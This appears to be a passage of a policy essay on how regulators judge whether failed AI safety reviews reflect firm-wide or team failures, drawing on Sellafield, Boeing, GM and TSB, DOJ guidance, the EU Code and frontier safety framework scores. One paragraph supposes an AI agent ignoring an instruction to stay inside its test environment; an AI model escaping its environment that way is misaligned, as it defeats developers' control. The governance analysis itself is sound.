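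Even an honest company may stop investigating too early. *Assigning blame too quickly for failures at work can backfire* (Zillman, 2015) reports on a study in the *Academy of Management Journal*, which found that companies deal less adequately with failures they can trace to one person than with failures that have broader causes. An internal inquiry that traces a failure to one person is therefore weak evidence of a team error until somebody has checked the safeguards that should have caught the mistake.

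### When one defect disables several controls

Controls must fail independently for several to protect a company much better than one. Suppose two checks each miss one dangerous model in ten. Together they will miss about one in a hundred if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same defect causes every miss, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Sellafield, which handles nuclear waste in the north of England, found in 2010 that five of about 5,000 bags of waste had wrongly passed as harmless and that four of them had gone to a landfill site. The bags had gone through two monitoring machines, the second serving as a final check on the first. Each machine had one detector for low doses of radiation and another for higher doses. The high-dose detectors multiplied their readings by a figure that someone had to set. The manufacturer delivered them with the figure at zero and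 nobody changed it, so both machines recorded a dose of zero for any bag above the low-dose detector's range.

The prosecution listed six chances to avoid or find the mistake. Sellafield had no system to make sure the detectors were set correctly, and its trials never tested the high-dose detectors. Staff had also measured each bag by hand, a check that did not depend on the faulty setting, but nobody compared those results with the machines'. The company found the problem by chance during a training exercise, about five months after the machines came into full use.

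One wrong setting had caused two monitors to fail. The judge called the failure "not isolated but systemic" because of the lack of established procedures for setting up and checking the equipment, and a lax custom for which senior managers shared responsibility. His finding did not depend on the number of failed monitors or causes. The Court of Appeal put the culpability at medium, because the company had been clearly negligent, and upheld a £700,000 fine although the waste had in effect harmed nobody.

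Larch's swapped files had a similar effect, since they disabled the capability test, the safeguards tests and the monitoring together. A regulator would exaggerate the case if it listed three separate failures, but it would also be wrong to blame only the file name. A company that lets every later control depend on one unchecked number has made a decision about how its whole review works.

### How much three misses prove

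Suppose that a sound review misses 1% of unsafe releases and a broken review misses 20%. A regulator finds that a developer put 20 unsafe releases through its review, which should have stopped them all, and that it missed three. If each release was a separate chance to fail, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly three misses, where *p* is the rate at which the review misses unsafe releases:

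Probability = 1,140 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)¹⁷

There are 1,140 ways to choose which three of the 20 releases the review missed. The other two terms are the chance of missing those three and the chance of catching the remaining 17.

- With a sound review, the result is 1,140 × 0.01³ × 0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.00096, or about 1 in 1,000.
- With a broken review, it is 1,140 × 0.2³ × 0.8¹⁷ ≈ 0.205, or about 1 in 5.

Dividing the second result by the first gives about 214, so three misses are about 214 times likelier under a broken review.

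The probability that the review is broken also depends on how common broken reviews are, so the three misses do not make a broken review 214 times likelier. If one developer in ten has a broken review, the misses raise the probability for this developer from 10% to about 96%. If only one in a hundred does, they raise it from 1% to about 68%. The result also depends heavily on the two assumed miss rates, which are invented for the example. If a sound review misses 5% of unsafe releases instead of 1%, the figure of 214 falls to about 3.4.

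A common cause can reverse the result. Suppose the three releases were versions of one model and the company relied on the same mislabelled file for all of them. The review then had 18 separate chances to fail instead of 20, and failed once. The probability of this is about 15% if the review is sound and 8% if it is broken, so the evidence now slightly favours a sound review. But the regulator still has to ask why one mislabelled file was enough to let three releases pass every check. If the reason is a flaw in a shared control, the failure is firm-wide, even though the probabilities favour a sound review.

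The regulator may also not know how many unsafe releases there were. It usually hears about a miss because something went wrong. If the review stopped a dangerous model and the developers retrained it, there may be no record that the review worked. If a dangerous model shipped and harmed nobody, the regulator may never learn of the miss. Three misses out of 45 unsafe releases would fit both kinds of review about equally well, but three out of 60 would be about 24 times as likely under a sound review.

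A regulator should therefore ask for records of the releases that the review stopped as well as those it missed. A developer has good reason to keep these records, since they may be the best evidence that its review works. Without them, the calculation is little more than a guess, and the regulator would do better to examine the controls directly.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an evaluator at Larch uploads the wrong results once, the model ships the same day, and the company has never assigned anyone to check results a second time. The failure affects one team and one release and lasts a day, and nobody had warned of it. The answers to most of the six questions suggest a team error, but the answer about another control should prevail, so the failure is firm-wide. Without a second check, any evaluator's mistake about any model would get through, and the PCAOB treats the lack of a needed control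 as a deficiency in design.

The Whirlpool case shows that how much the company is to blame is a separate matter. A fire alarm contractor was working on a raised platform beside an overhead conveyor at a factory. Maintenance workers who did not know he had returned from his coffee break set the conveyor moving. It knocked the platform over, and he later died of his injuries. The workers could not see him, and the trial judge thought a second person should have been with him. The judge still found the company's culpability low, because it had issued a permit for the work, assessed the risk of working at height and walked through the job with the contractor two days earlier. The company also had an exemplary safety record.

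An AI developer without a second check would find it harder to earn the same leniency. Under the sentencing guideline, failing to adopt recognised industry standards is a sign of high culpability. Leading developers already describe internal reviewers in their published frameworks, so a company that has read those frameworks can hardly claim it was unaware of the practice.

Conversely, many unrelated errors look worse than one, but they may reveal little about the company if each was minor and somebody caught it. In one year, for example, a developer might finish a cybersecurity test late, mislabel a chart in a biology report and leave a monitoring alert unread for a day. Auditors combine deficiencies when they affect the same account or the same part of the control system, because together they make a serious error more likely. A regulator could likewise combine errors that weaken protection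 against the same danger. If the developer's three errors had all concerned biological misuse, they might have left a gap that none of them would have created alone.

Errors that look unrelated may also share a cause, such as too few staff or a fixed launch date. Managers who keep seeing small errors and change nothing eventually become part of the cause. In the case of the injured boy, the Court of Appeal found no specific failure by Network Rail's senior managers, but it held that the company's record of previous level-crossing offences reflected on them. The regulator should look for when somebody senior had enough reports to see a pattern.

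In a very small developer, one team may be the whole company. If the same dozen people train the model, test it and decide on its release, counting the teams involved in an error can't show whether the failure was firm-wide. Auditors face a similar problem in small companies with too few accountants to separate duties properly. The PCAOB allows such a company to use different controls and has auditors judge whether those work. It also warns that senior managers in small companies often carry out controls themselves, which makes it more important to stop them overriding the rules. For this, a small company might rely on closer supervision by the board's audit committee.

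For a small AI developer, the equivalent might be an outside evaluator who sees the raw results, or a director who does not work on the model and can delay its release. The regulator would ask whether anyone other than the person who made the mistake could have caught it. If the founder ran the tests, read the results and approved the launch, nobody else could have. The sentencing guideline has separate, lower scales of fines for small organisations, and an AI regulator could do the same. But a dangerous model does as much damage whatever the size of the company that releases it, so a small company still needs a second check that works.

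## How Boeing, General Motors and TSB were judged

Prosecutors and regulators in older industries have often had to choose between blaming a few employees and blaming the whole company. At Boeing, American prosecutors attributed the offence to two employees and trusted the company to reform itself. At General Motors, they charged the company and none of its staff. In Britain, two regulators fined the bank TSB, and one of them later fined the executive in charge of its technology. The TSB case is the closest to a pre-deployment safety review, because the launch of the bank's new computer system failed despite elaborate checks beforehand.

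### Boeing and its two technical pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down, played a role in both crashes, according to Deccan Herald's *Boeing reaches $2.5 billion settlement with US over 737 Max*.

Before airlines could fly the new model, a group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much extra training their pilots needed. Two of Boeing's technical pilots deceived that group about MCAS, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the company. The FAA therefore based its training requirement on incomplete and inaccurate information. Boeing saved an estimated $243.6 million by avoiding training in full flight simulators.

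In January 2021, the department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years and drop the charge if Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing admitted responsibility for what the pilots did and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, including sums Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million was compensation for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, equal to what Boeing had saved on training.

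Prosecutors decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, an outsider who checks a company's reforms and reports to the government. They reasoned that the misconduct was not pervasive, that few employees took part and that senior management did not facilitate it. They also had some evidence that the company as a whole was not hiding the MCAS software, because other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials, responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, about its expanded role.

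However, the agreement also lists reforms that seem large for an offence by two people. Boeing had created a permanent safety committee of its board and centralised safety work previously scattered across the company. It had also made all its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the business units. This last change suggests that Boeing saw a problem in who its engineers answered to, though any company might make such reforms after 346 deaths. The Chronicle's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle fraud charges* reports that lawyers for some of the families called the pilots' conduct "just the tip of the iceberg". Shareholders separately sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety.

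Prosecutors also took one technical pilot to trial, and the jury acquitted him. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the failure of Boeing's corporate culture, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Nobody can tell from the verdict whether the jurors believed this. But the defence was predictable, because an employee on trial has every reason to show how many other people were at fault. Prosecutors had already made their own position awkward by signing a document that played down everyone else's role.

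In May 2024, the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. This finding concerned the whole company, but no court tested it because the agreement left the decision to the prosecutors alone. The finding does not prove that misconduct was widespread when the pilots deceived the FAA, but it suggests that prosecutors had drawn the wrong conclusion from the small number of people involved. Even if only two employees lied, the company may have had no reliable way to catch others who did the same.

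Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty and serve probation. The judge rejected the deal that December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department gave up on a conviction and signed a non-prosecution agreement that let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant. The agreement required Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including about $444.5 million for a victims' fund, according to Hoodline's *Boeing Crash Families Shot Down as Appeals Court Slams Door on Case* (2026).

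The judge disagreed with the prosecutors but dismissed the case in November 2025, only because disagreement alone gave him no power to refuse. He pointed out that a year earlier the government had insisted Boeing could not repair its culture without an independent monitor. The department replied that Boeing had since made "meaningful progress". It also argued that it might lose at trial. The judge called that argument "unserious" because the department held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer.

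The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026, and in May it declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Boeing will avoid prosecution as long as it complies with the 2025 agreement, according to ch-aviation. The threat of prosecution may be weak, however. Families who opposed the dismissal argued that the time limit for bringing charges had expired, so the government could not prosecute Boeing even if the company broke its promises again.

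### The ignition switch at General Motors

General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. It could slip out of the "run" position, which cut off the engine and could keep the airbags from deploying in a crash. GM recalled about 2.6 million of them in 2014. Death counts vary widely. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. That month, PropertyCasualty360's *GM to pay $900 million after probe* (2015) linked the switch to at least 124 deaths, and Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* linked it to at least 169.

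The criminal case against GM was about what the company did once it knew of the danger, rather than its choice of a weak switch, which could have been one team's error. Prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal the defect from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator. GM admitted that it failed to tell the regulator and the public about the defect from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014, according to *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*. The Juneau Empire referred to evidence that legal and engineering staff had concealed the problem for nearly a decade.

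In September 2015, GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years. GM also announced it would spend $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits. Prosecutors charged no employees but said their investigation was continuing. Critics reasonably objected that they had let individuals off, since a company's shareholders ultimately bear the cost of a forfeiture and the managers who kept quiet may lose nothing.

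The monitor's instructions indicate what prosecutors thought was broken. He had to examine how GM passed on allegations and engineering analyses from lawsuits to the people who decided on recalls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors* (2015). He also had to check whether GM followed its own recall process and dealt properly with known defects in the used cars it certified. An AI developer could also fail to pass on information from legal claims. Its lawyers might receive a complaint that a model had helped someone attack a computer network, for example, and settle it without telling the team testing the next model.

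GM's other recalls support the decision to treat this as a failure of the company. GM recalled more than 30 million vehicles in 2014, and many of the recalls beyond the original 2.6 million cars also involved defective ignition switches, as Michigan Public (2015) reported. One bad choice of part would not explain all of these. Some may have been precautionary, however. A company under criminal investigation has good reason to recall anything doubtful, and the whole American car industry set a record for recalls that year.

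GM does not seem to have lost many customers over the scandal, as its American sales rose 5.3% in 2014. Regulators should not rely on bad publicity as part of the punishment.

### TSB's 972-page launch memo

TSB had about 5.2 million customers and ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's system, which Sabadell's technology arm, SABIS, would build and operate. Once TSB had moved its customers' data, it would be practically impossible to go back. An AI developer would have similar difficulty withdrawing a model it had published for anyone to download.

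TSB made the switch over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. On the Monday, only about one in ten attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. Customers telephoned instead and waited around 90 minutes, or went to branches where the equipment was also failing. The bank did not return to normal until December. It received 225,492 complaints in the year after the move and paid £32.7 million in redress, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). (The Financial Conduct Authority, or FCA, supervises how British financial firms treat their customers.)

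On paper, TSB's preparations were thorough. The bank had all three lines of defence, including a risk department and internal audit. Each business department had to answer a long list of questions, store its evidence in a shared data room and sign a statement that it was ready. Outside consultants produced more than 40 reports. Before the launch, the board received a 972-page memo containing the signed statements, the opinions of the risk and audit departments and a recommendation to go ahead.

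TSB left out the most important test of its new system. The system used two data centres running side by side, so that one could carry on if the other failed, and TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. A few weeks before the launch, its IT department accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The department decided this informally, outside the committee responsible for testing, and neither documented the decision nor referred it upwards. It had considered the risk that the full test would disrupt services already in use, but not the risk of leaving it out. The FCA concluded that the full test would probably have revealed a fault that later kept customers out of internet and mobile banking.

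The regulators asked why nobody else at the bank had caught the problem, and found weaknesses going back to the start of the project in December 2015. Describing the failure as one department skipping one test makes it look like a team error.

One was the timetable, which TSB had set by picking a launch date and planning backwards from it. In September 2017 it realised it would miss that date, and only nine days later it publicly announced a launch in early 2018. The board did not approve a new plan until almost a month after that. The new plan soon slipped too, so TSB ran tests in parallel that it had intended to run one after another. In January 2018 the risk department warned executives that an April launch would mean departing from three of the principles TSB had adopted to keep the project safe. The last tests finished the day before the board met to decide whether to launch.

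The evidence that the supplier, SABIS, was ready was also weak. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, assured the board of this readiness in a single paragraph, based on a letter from SABIS that was not in the board's papers. The letter mentioned tests that SABIS had yet to complete, and it relied on assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, most of which came with caveats. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of British banks, describes these documents as, to some extent, statements of good intention or expectation rather than fact. Several of the board's many apparent layers of assurance about SABIS depended on the supplier's own optimism.

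TSB's directors were in much the same position as Larch's reviewer when she saw only a summary of the test results, except that they could have asked for anything they wanted, while she had no right to see more. A report to the board in October 2017 had even warned that TSB still could not understand all the risks of relying on SABIS.

The auditors also missed chances to help. Internal audit had required evidence that SABIS was keeping accurate records of how it had built the system. In February 2018, internal audit dropped the requirement because TSB had decided that other documents were sufficient. Senior IT staff thought this premature, but one wrote in an email that they would "stay quiet with audit" while continuing to press for the information. The auditors judged SABIS partly on services that were already running, without making clear that these were simpler than the ones about to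 launch. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it relied on last year's tests of a weaker model.

In December 2022 the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. Without a 30% discount for settling, the total would have been £69.5 million. The PRA accepted that the breaches were neither deliberate nor reckless. Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* puts the bill for repairs and compensation after the failure at £366 million, far more than the fines, and adds that the chief executive lost his job.

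Four months later, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after the same discount. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), he had relied too heavily on the letter from SABIS and had not made sure that TSB reassessed the supplier after problems with the first services to go live. He had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB, which made an independent check on its assurances more valuable. The PRA gave him some credit for playing a key part in postponing the original launch and for believing throughout that the bank would not move until it was ready.

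The fine on Abarca did not reduce TSB's fine. The PRA had already established that the bank's planning, governance and risk management were inadequate, and it then penalised him for the part that was his responsibility. It said his failings contributed to some of the bank's breaches. In the Boeing case, prosecutors treated the company more leniently partly because only a few people had taken part in the wrongdoing.

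It is too early to say whether the fines made TSB safer. Its chief executive apologised and said the bank had since transformed its business (Vixio, *TSB Apologises After £48.6m Fine*). The FCA separately fined TSB £10.9 million for its treatment of customers in financial difficulty and criticised its "woeful systems and controls" (Financial Conduct Authority, *FCA fines TSB £10.9m over treatment of customers in financial difficulty*). The second case suggests that TSB's controls were also weak outside the computer project, but it is not evidence that the bank relapsed afterwards.

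### The six questions applied

None of these authorities used the six questions set out earlier for telling a firm-wide failure from a team error, but the questions help explain why some of their decisions look better than others.

| Question | Boeing | General Motors | TSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the failure spread? | Two pilots, according to prosecutors in 2021; compliance across the company, according to prosecutors in 2024 | Legal and engineering staff, according to the Juneau Empire | The IT, risk and audit departments, and the board |
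| How many independent controls failed? | Unclear; the FAA's training decision depended on what the pilots told it | Unclear | Fewer than it seemed, because several relied on the supplier's assurances |
| How long did it last? | Prosecutors still found compliance inadequate more than three years after the 2021 agreement | Almost two years by GM's admission, and perhaps nearly a decade | About three years, including the months of repair |
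| Did anyone raise a warning? | Other staff told different FAA officials about the software's expanded role | Lawsuits did, but the news may not have reached the people who decided on recalls | Yes, to executives and the board |
| Was there a common cause? | Corporate culture, in the judge's view | Poor sharing of safety information, judging by the monitor's instructions | A launch date chosen before the plan |
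| Should another control have caught it? | Yes, closer supervision of what pilots told regulators | Yes, the recall process | Yes, the testing committee, which never saw the decision |

In 2021, the prosecutors in the Boeing case gave most weight to how many people were involved and whether senior managers had helped them. These facts matter to how much the company was to blame, but they are much less useful for deciding whether it needed a monitor, which depends on whether its controls would catch another deception. TSB's regulators examined the controls directly, so their conclusion would have held even if a single engineer had agreed to drop the test.

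Three famous cases cannot show how often authorities misjudge whether a failure was company-wide or confined to one team. All three companies had caused enough harm to make a wider failure likely, and all three were investigated at length. Few people hear about the cases in which a regulator correctly decides that one team made a mistake and the rest of the company was sound.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

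TSB's regulators could enforce much broader duties than any AI regulator can. The PRA's rules require a bank to act with due skill, care and diligence, and to organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively. The PRA also had detailed rules on outsourcing. Under SB 53, a developer might not breach the law by dropping a test that its framework never mentioned. The EU's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is closer to the PRA's rules, but the AI Office has little enforcement history to show how much care that duty requires.

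Boeing's offence also depended on a regulator having to make a decision. The pilots misled an FAA group that had to set the training requirements before airlines flew the aircraft. Neither California nor the EU requires official approval before a frontier model is released, so a developer can release an inadequately tested model without having to deceive anyone.

Inspectors did not prevent any of these failures either. NHTSA faced criticism for missing GM's defect, the FAA accepted what Boeing's pilots told it, and the PRA had warned TSB at the outset that an operational failure could be especially damaging for a young bank. Standing supervision was more useful afterwards, when investigators could compare what the companies had done with settled rules and official records. In TSB's case, they also had a formal statement of Abarca's responsibilities, which covered the risk that the move would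 make the bank's systems unstable. An AI regulator may not have a document like this.

Harm from AI may also be harder to detect. TSB knew within hours that its launch had failed, because customers could not log in. A model that can help someone make a weapon may work perfectly for everyone else, and months may pass before anyone misuses it. But if the developer has kept the released version of the model, an investigator can run the missing test and check whether it reveals the danger, whereas the FCA could only say that the test TSB missed would probably have found the fault.

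## Judging whether the safety controls were well designed

An authority can judge a control's design largely from documents, such as the rules in force on the day of the release, the organisation chart, the budget and the test plan. To judge whether staff followed those rules, it needs records from many releases. It usually assesses design first, because there is little point in checking how carefully staff carried out a control that could not have worked.

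### Examining a control step by step

An assessor looking into Larch's release would begin by naming the risk precisely, for example "a novice uses the model to grow and handle a dangerous pathogen". The assessor can then ask at which point each control would stop the novice, which a label as vague as "biological misuse" doesn't allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve developers, found that few publish scenarios this specific, though Meta and xAI do. xAI's framework describes five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon.

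The assessor then lists the controls meant to address the risk. At Larch these are the capability test, the independent review and the monitoring. If a company has no control for a risk it should have foreseen, the design has failed and the assessor can stop there. New kinds of danger are the most likely to be missed, since none of the twelve developers committed to a process for finding risks outside the categories it already knew about.

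Next, the assessor supposes that everyone followed the rules and asks whether the control would have worked. It helps to consider several faults, not only the one that happened. The evaluator might swap two files, but she might also use questions that are too easy, test a version that refuses to answer, or finish before the engineers make a last change to the model. Larch's reviewer, with only a summary to read, would probably miss all four. If a reviewer could catch three of these faults but missed the fourth, the control would be much better than an accident caused by the fourth would suggest.

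The assessor also has to take the control apart. Here is the result for Larch's independent review, in the version of the story where the reviewer saw only a summary:

| Part of the control | Question | Larch's review |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What starts the control, and can anyone avoid it? | A planned release starts it, but a later change to the model does not |
| Threshold | Which result requires action? | 60 correct answers out of 100, with no rule for a suspiciously low score |
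| Owner | Who must carry it out, and who takes over if that person is away? | One named reviewer |
| Resources | Does the owner have enough time, staff and information? | No, because she cannot open the raw results |
| Power to stop a release | Who can delay the launch, and who can overrule them? | Only the head of the product division, whose bonus depends on the launch date |

Finally, the assessor considers what protection would remain if the control failed. Larch would have none, because its monitoring depends on the same wrong score. The company's ability to withdraw the model also matters. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot get it back, so it needs stronger checks before release than a company that can switch off access.

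### The three questions American prosecutors ask

American prosecutors already have official questions for judging a compliance programme, meaning the policies, staff and checks a company uses to try to prevent and detect crime. The questions are in the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, whose current edition dates from September 2024. In December 2026 the Attorney General, Todd Blanche, supplemented it with a memo on AI, which covers companies that develop AI as well as those that use it (Department of Justice, 2026). Under the memo, prosecutors should ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did (Robinson, 2026).

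The memo applies the three questions that, as Robinson reports, prosecutors already use: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and power, and whether it works in practice. The second question corrects a weakness in the assessor's procedure. Suppose Larch gave its reviewer 2,000 pages of raw files on the afternoon before the launch. The control would work if she followed it exactly, but she wouldn't have time to. TSB's directors had much the same problem with their 972-page memo.

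The memo also covers work that a company has delegated to AI. Prosecutors should examine what the company permitted, who was responsible for oversight, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. Technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that a programme is effective. By the same reasoning, a developer needs a barrier that keeps an AI agent inside its test environment even if the agent ignores an instruction to stay there, because the instruction alone is not a control.

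Some of the questions added in 2024 are also useful for AI developers. Prosecutors should ask whether a company has a process for identifying risks from new technology, and whether it manages AI risk as part of its wider risk management, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises Its Evaluation Of Corporate Compliance Policy To Consider How Companies Address Risks*. They should also ask whether anything the company does discourages employees from reporting misconduct, as Radical Compliance's *Revamped Compliance Program Guidance!* notes. An assessor at Larch would want to know what happened to the reviewer after she wrote her note about the odd score.

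These questions are for criminal cases, however, and releasing a dangerous model may not be a crime. The memo creates no legal obligations and prescribes no particular test or compliance structure. An AI regulator could use the questions, but it would have to decide for itself how much time or power is adequate.

### What the EU Code adds

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific about who should do what. Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four tasks: overseeing the company's risk processes, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that the processes are adequate. They also commit to spreading these tasks across the organisation, including the board, executives and operational teams. An assessor can list who does each task and see where one person has too many. At Larch, the head of the product division both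 manages the risk and decides whether the company has managed it well enough.

Under the Code, the resources that risk staff need include access to information and enough computing power, as well as people and money. An evaluation team that has to compete with product teams for computing time may run fewer or weaker tests, even if nobody orders it to.

An investigator can assess a company's risk culture using indicators in the Code. These include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. Good survey results don't prove that a company listens to its staff, but a company that has never asked its evaluators has little basis for claiming that they would speak up.

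Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least once a year after a model reaches the market, and sooner if they have grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. The assessment covers adequacy and adherence, which correspond roughly to control design and control operation. It may be the most useful of the Code's required documents to an investigator, because it records what the company thought of the framework's design before anything went wrong.

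### How twelve developers scored

Developers' published frameworks leave out much of what an assessor would look for. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

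Each criterion gets a score from 0%, when the framework does not mention it, to 100%, when the framework meets it to the highest standard. A framework with some structure but important gaps gets 50%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the areas and another did it for governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

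Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A developer that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall by adopting one another's commitments. The median developer was furthest behind in governance, scoring 20% where the best existing commitments would earn 75%. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal audit.

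An authority should not use a low score as proof that a company's controls were defective. The study measures whether a framework contains a commitment but not how good the commitment is, so a developer could earn credit for a clear threshold that is far too high. It also can't detect a company's private good practices or its broken promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its tests), although its framework had committed the company to sharing evaluation results.

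Scoring also involves judgement. No developer received more than 10% for setting measurable limits on how often its safeguards against misuse may fail, yet xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions looks like such a limit. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the study, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, which produced the study, disclosed that it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic replaced the policy in question in February 2026.

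The scores on individual criteria are more useful to an authority than the totals. The individual scores show what a framework leaves out and which of the developer's competitors had already committed to something better.

### Five recurring defects

If a threshold is undefined, the company can decide whether the results matter after it has seen them. In many frameworks, companies promise to act when a model gives "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. A number is not always better, since an arbitrary one can give false confidence. A threshold is clear enough in practice if two competent people with the same results would reach the same decision. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself comes closer to this standard. It is reached when OpenAI makes progress comparable to the jump from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that such progress took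 in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. People could still disagree over what is comparable, but their disagreement would be about evidence.

Reporting lines can undermine a reviewer who has every formal power. If the head of product sets her pay and can replace her, she risks her career each time she delays a launch. Moving her to another department helps only if the product division can't then cut off her access to information. Boeing made a similar change for its engineers after the 737 MAX crashes. An assessor should find out who appoints the reviewer, who can remove her, and whom she can approach if her manager disagrees with her.

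A fixed launch date becomes a defect when late or worrying test results cannot move it, because the company then has to cut testing instead, as TSB did. The plan should also leave time to fix any problems found in testing and to test again. Frameworks could help by specifying when tests must happen. Anthropic's framework set testing intervals based on both time and growth in computing power, but seven of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on this point.

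Exceptions are sometimes necessary, for example to release an urgent security fix. A sound rule specifies who can grant an exception, on what grounds, for how long and with what substitute protection. The frameworks in the study often gave companies much more discretion. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had produced similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. A real argument for this is that a second dangerous model may add little to the risk from the first. But if every developer lowers its safeguards because its rivals' are weaker, protection can fall across the industry without anyone having judged the lower level safe.

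The last defect is rewriting the framework when a model gets close to a threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The timing does not prove why xAI removed them, and a company may have good reason to abandon a threshold that measures the wrong thing. The EU Code requires signatories to record how and why they changed a framework. Without such a record, an assessor would have to compare the dates of internal drafts with the dates of the test results. If the company knew the results before it relaxed the framework, it should have to justify the change with evidence that does not depend on the launch.

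### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a developer thinks its model is safe, which test results and company rules do not do on their own. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other dangerous industries have followed.

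In its safety case, Larch would claim that its model cannot help a novice grow a pathogen, and offer the score of 18 as evidence. The company would have to assume that the questions cover the difficult parts of the work, that the team tested a version that does not refuse, and that the report contains the right score. If Larch had to write these assumptions down, somebody might ask who had checked the score. Published work on AI can also leave out the argument linking evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues point to an example in which evidence is used to directly support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without any such argument.

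Their main complaint is that AI researchers have concentrated on the decision to deploy, and so treat a model as safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers also test, but they rely on careful decisions throughout an aircraft's development as well. On this view, a safety case for an AI model would begin before training, when it might record a decision to limit what the model learns about weapons, and continue until the company retires the model. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a partial version of this, in which some training runs could continue only with safety documentation.

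A serious objection to safety cases is that a team that has to argue for a model's safety may look for evidence that supports its conclusion. Greenblatt, a critic of the method, thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues accept that a badly made case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision, but reply that making a proper one involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Whether this happens depends on the company, so an assessor should give little credit for simply having a safety case. Earlier drafts would be more revealing. If none of them led the company to change a model, a test or a launch date, the document probably had little influence on its decisions.

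### Avoiding hindsight

People who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Once a model has helped someone attack a hospital, the test the developer skipped will look like an obvious one to run, even if the developer had fifty plausible tests to choose from and time to run only ten.

The Justice Department's guidance offers some protection against this. Under the December memo, misconduct alone does not show that a programme was ineffective, and prosecutors may credit a programme that gave AI risks appropriate attention and resources even though misconduct occurred. Under the 2024 guidance, prosecutors look at the programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision. A regulator that also assesses the two dates separately can reward a company for improving its controls without treating the improvement as an admission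 that the earlier controls were inadequate.

A regulator could also ask outside experts to review the company's documents as they stood just before the release, mixed with documents from releases that went well, without telling the experts which model caused harm. This would not work for incidents famous enough for the experts to recognise, but many are not.

The experts would still need a standard to apply, and the science of AI testing is too immature to have an agreed one. Nobody can yet estimate the probability of disaster from a benchmark score with much confidence.

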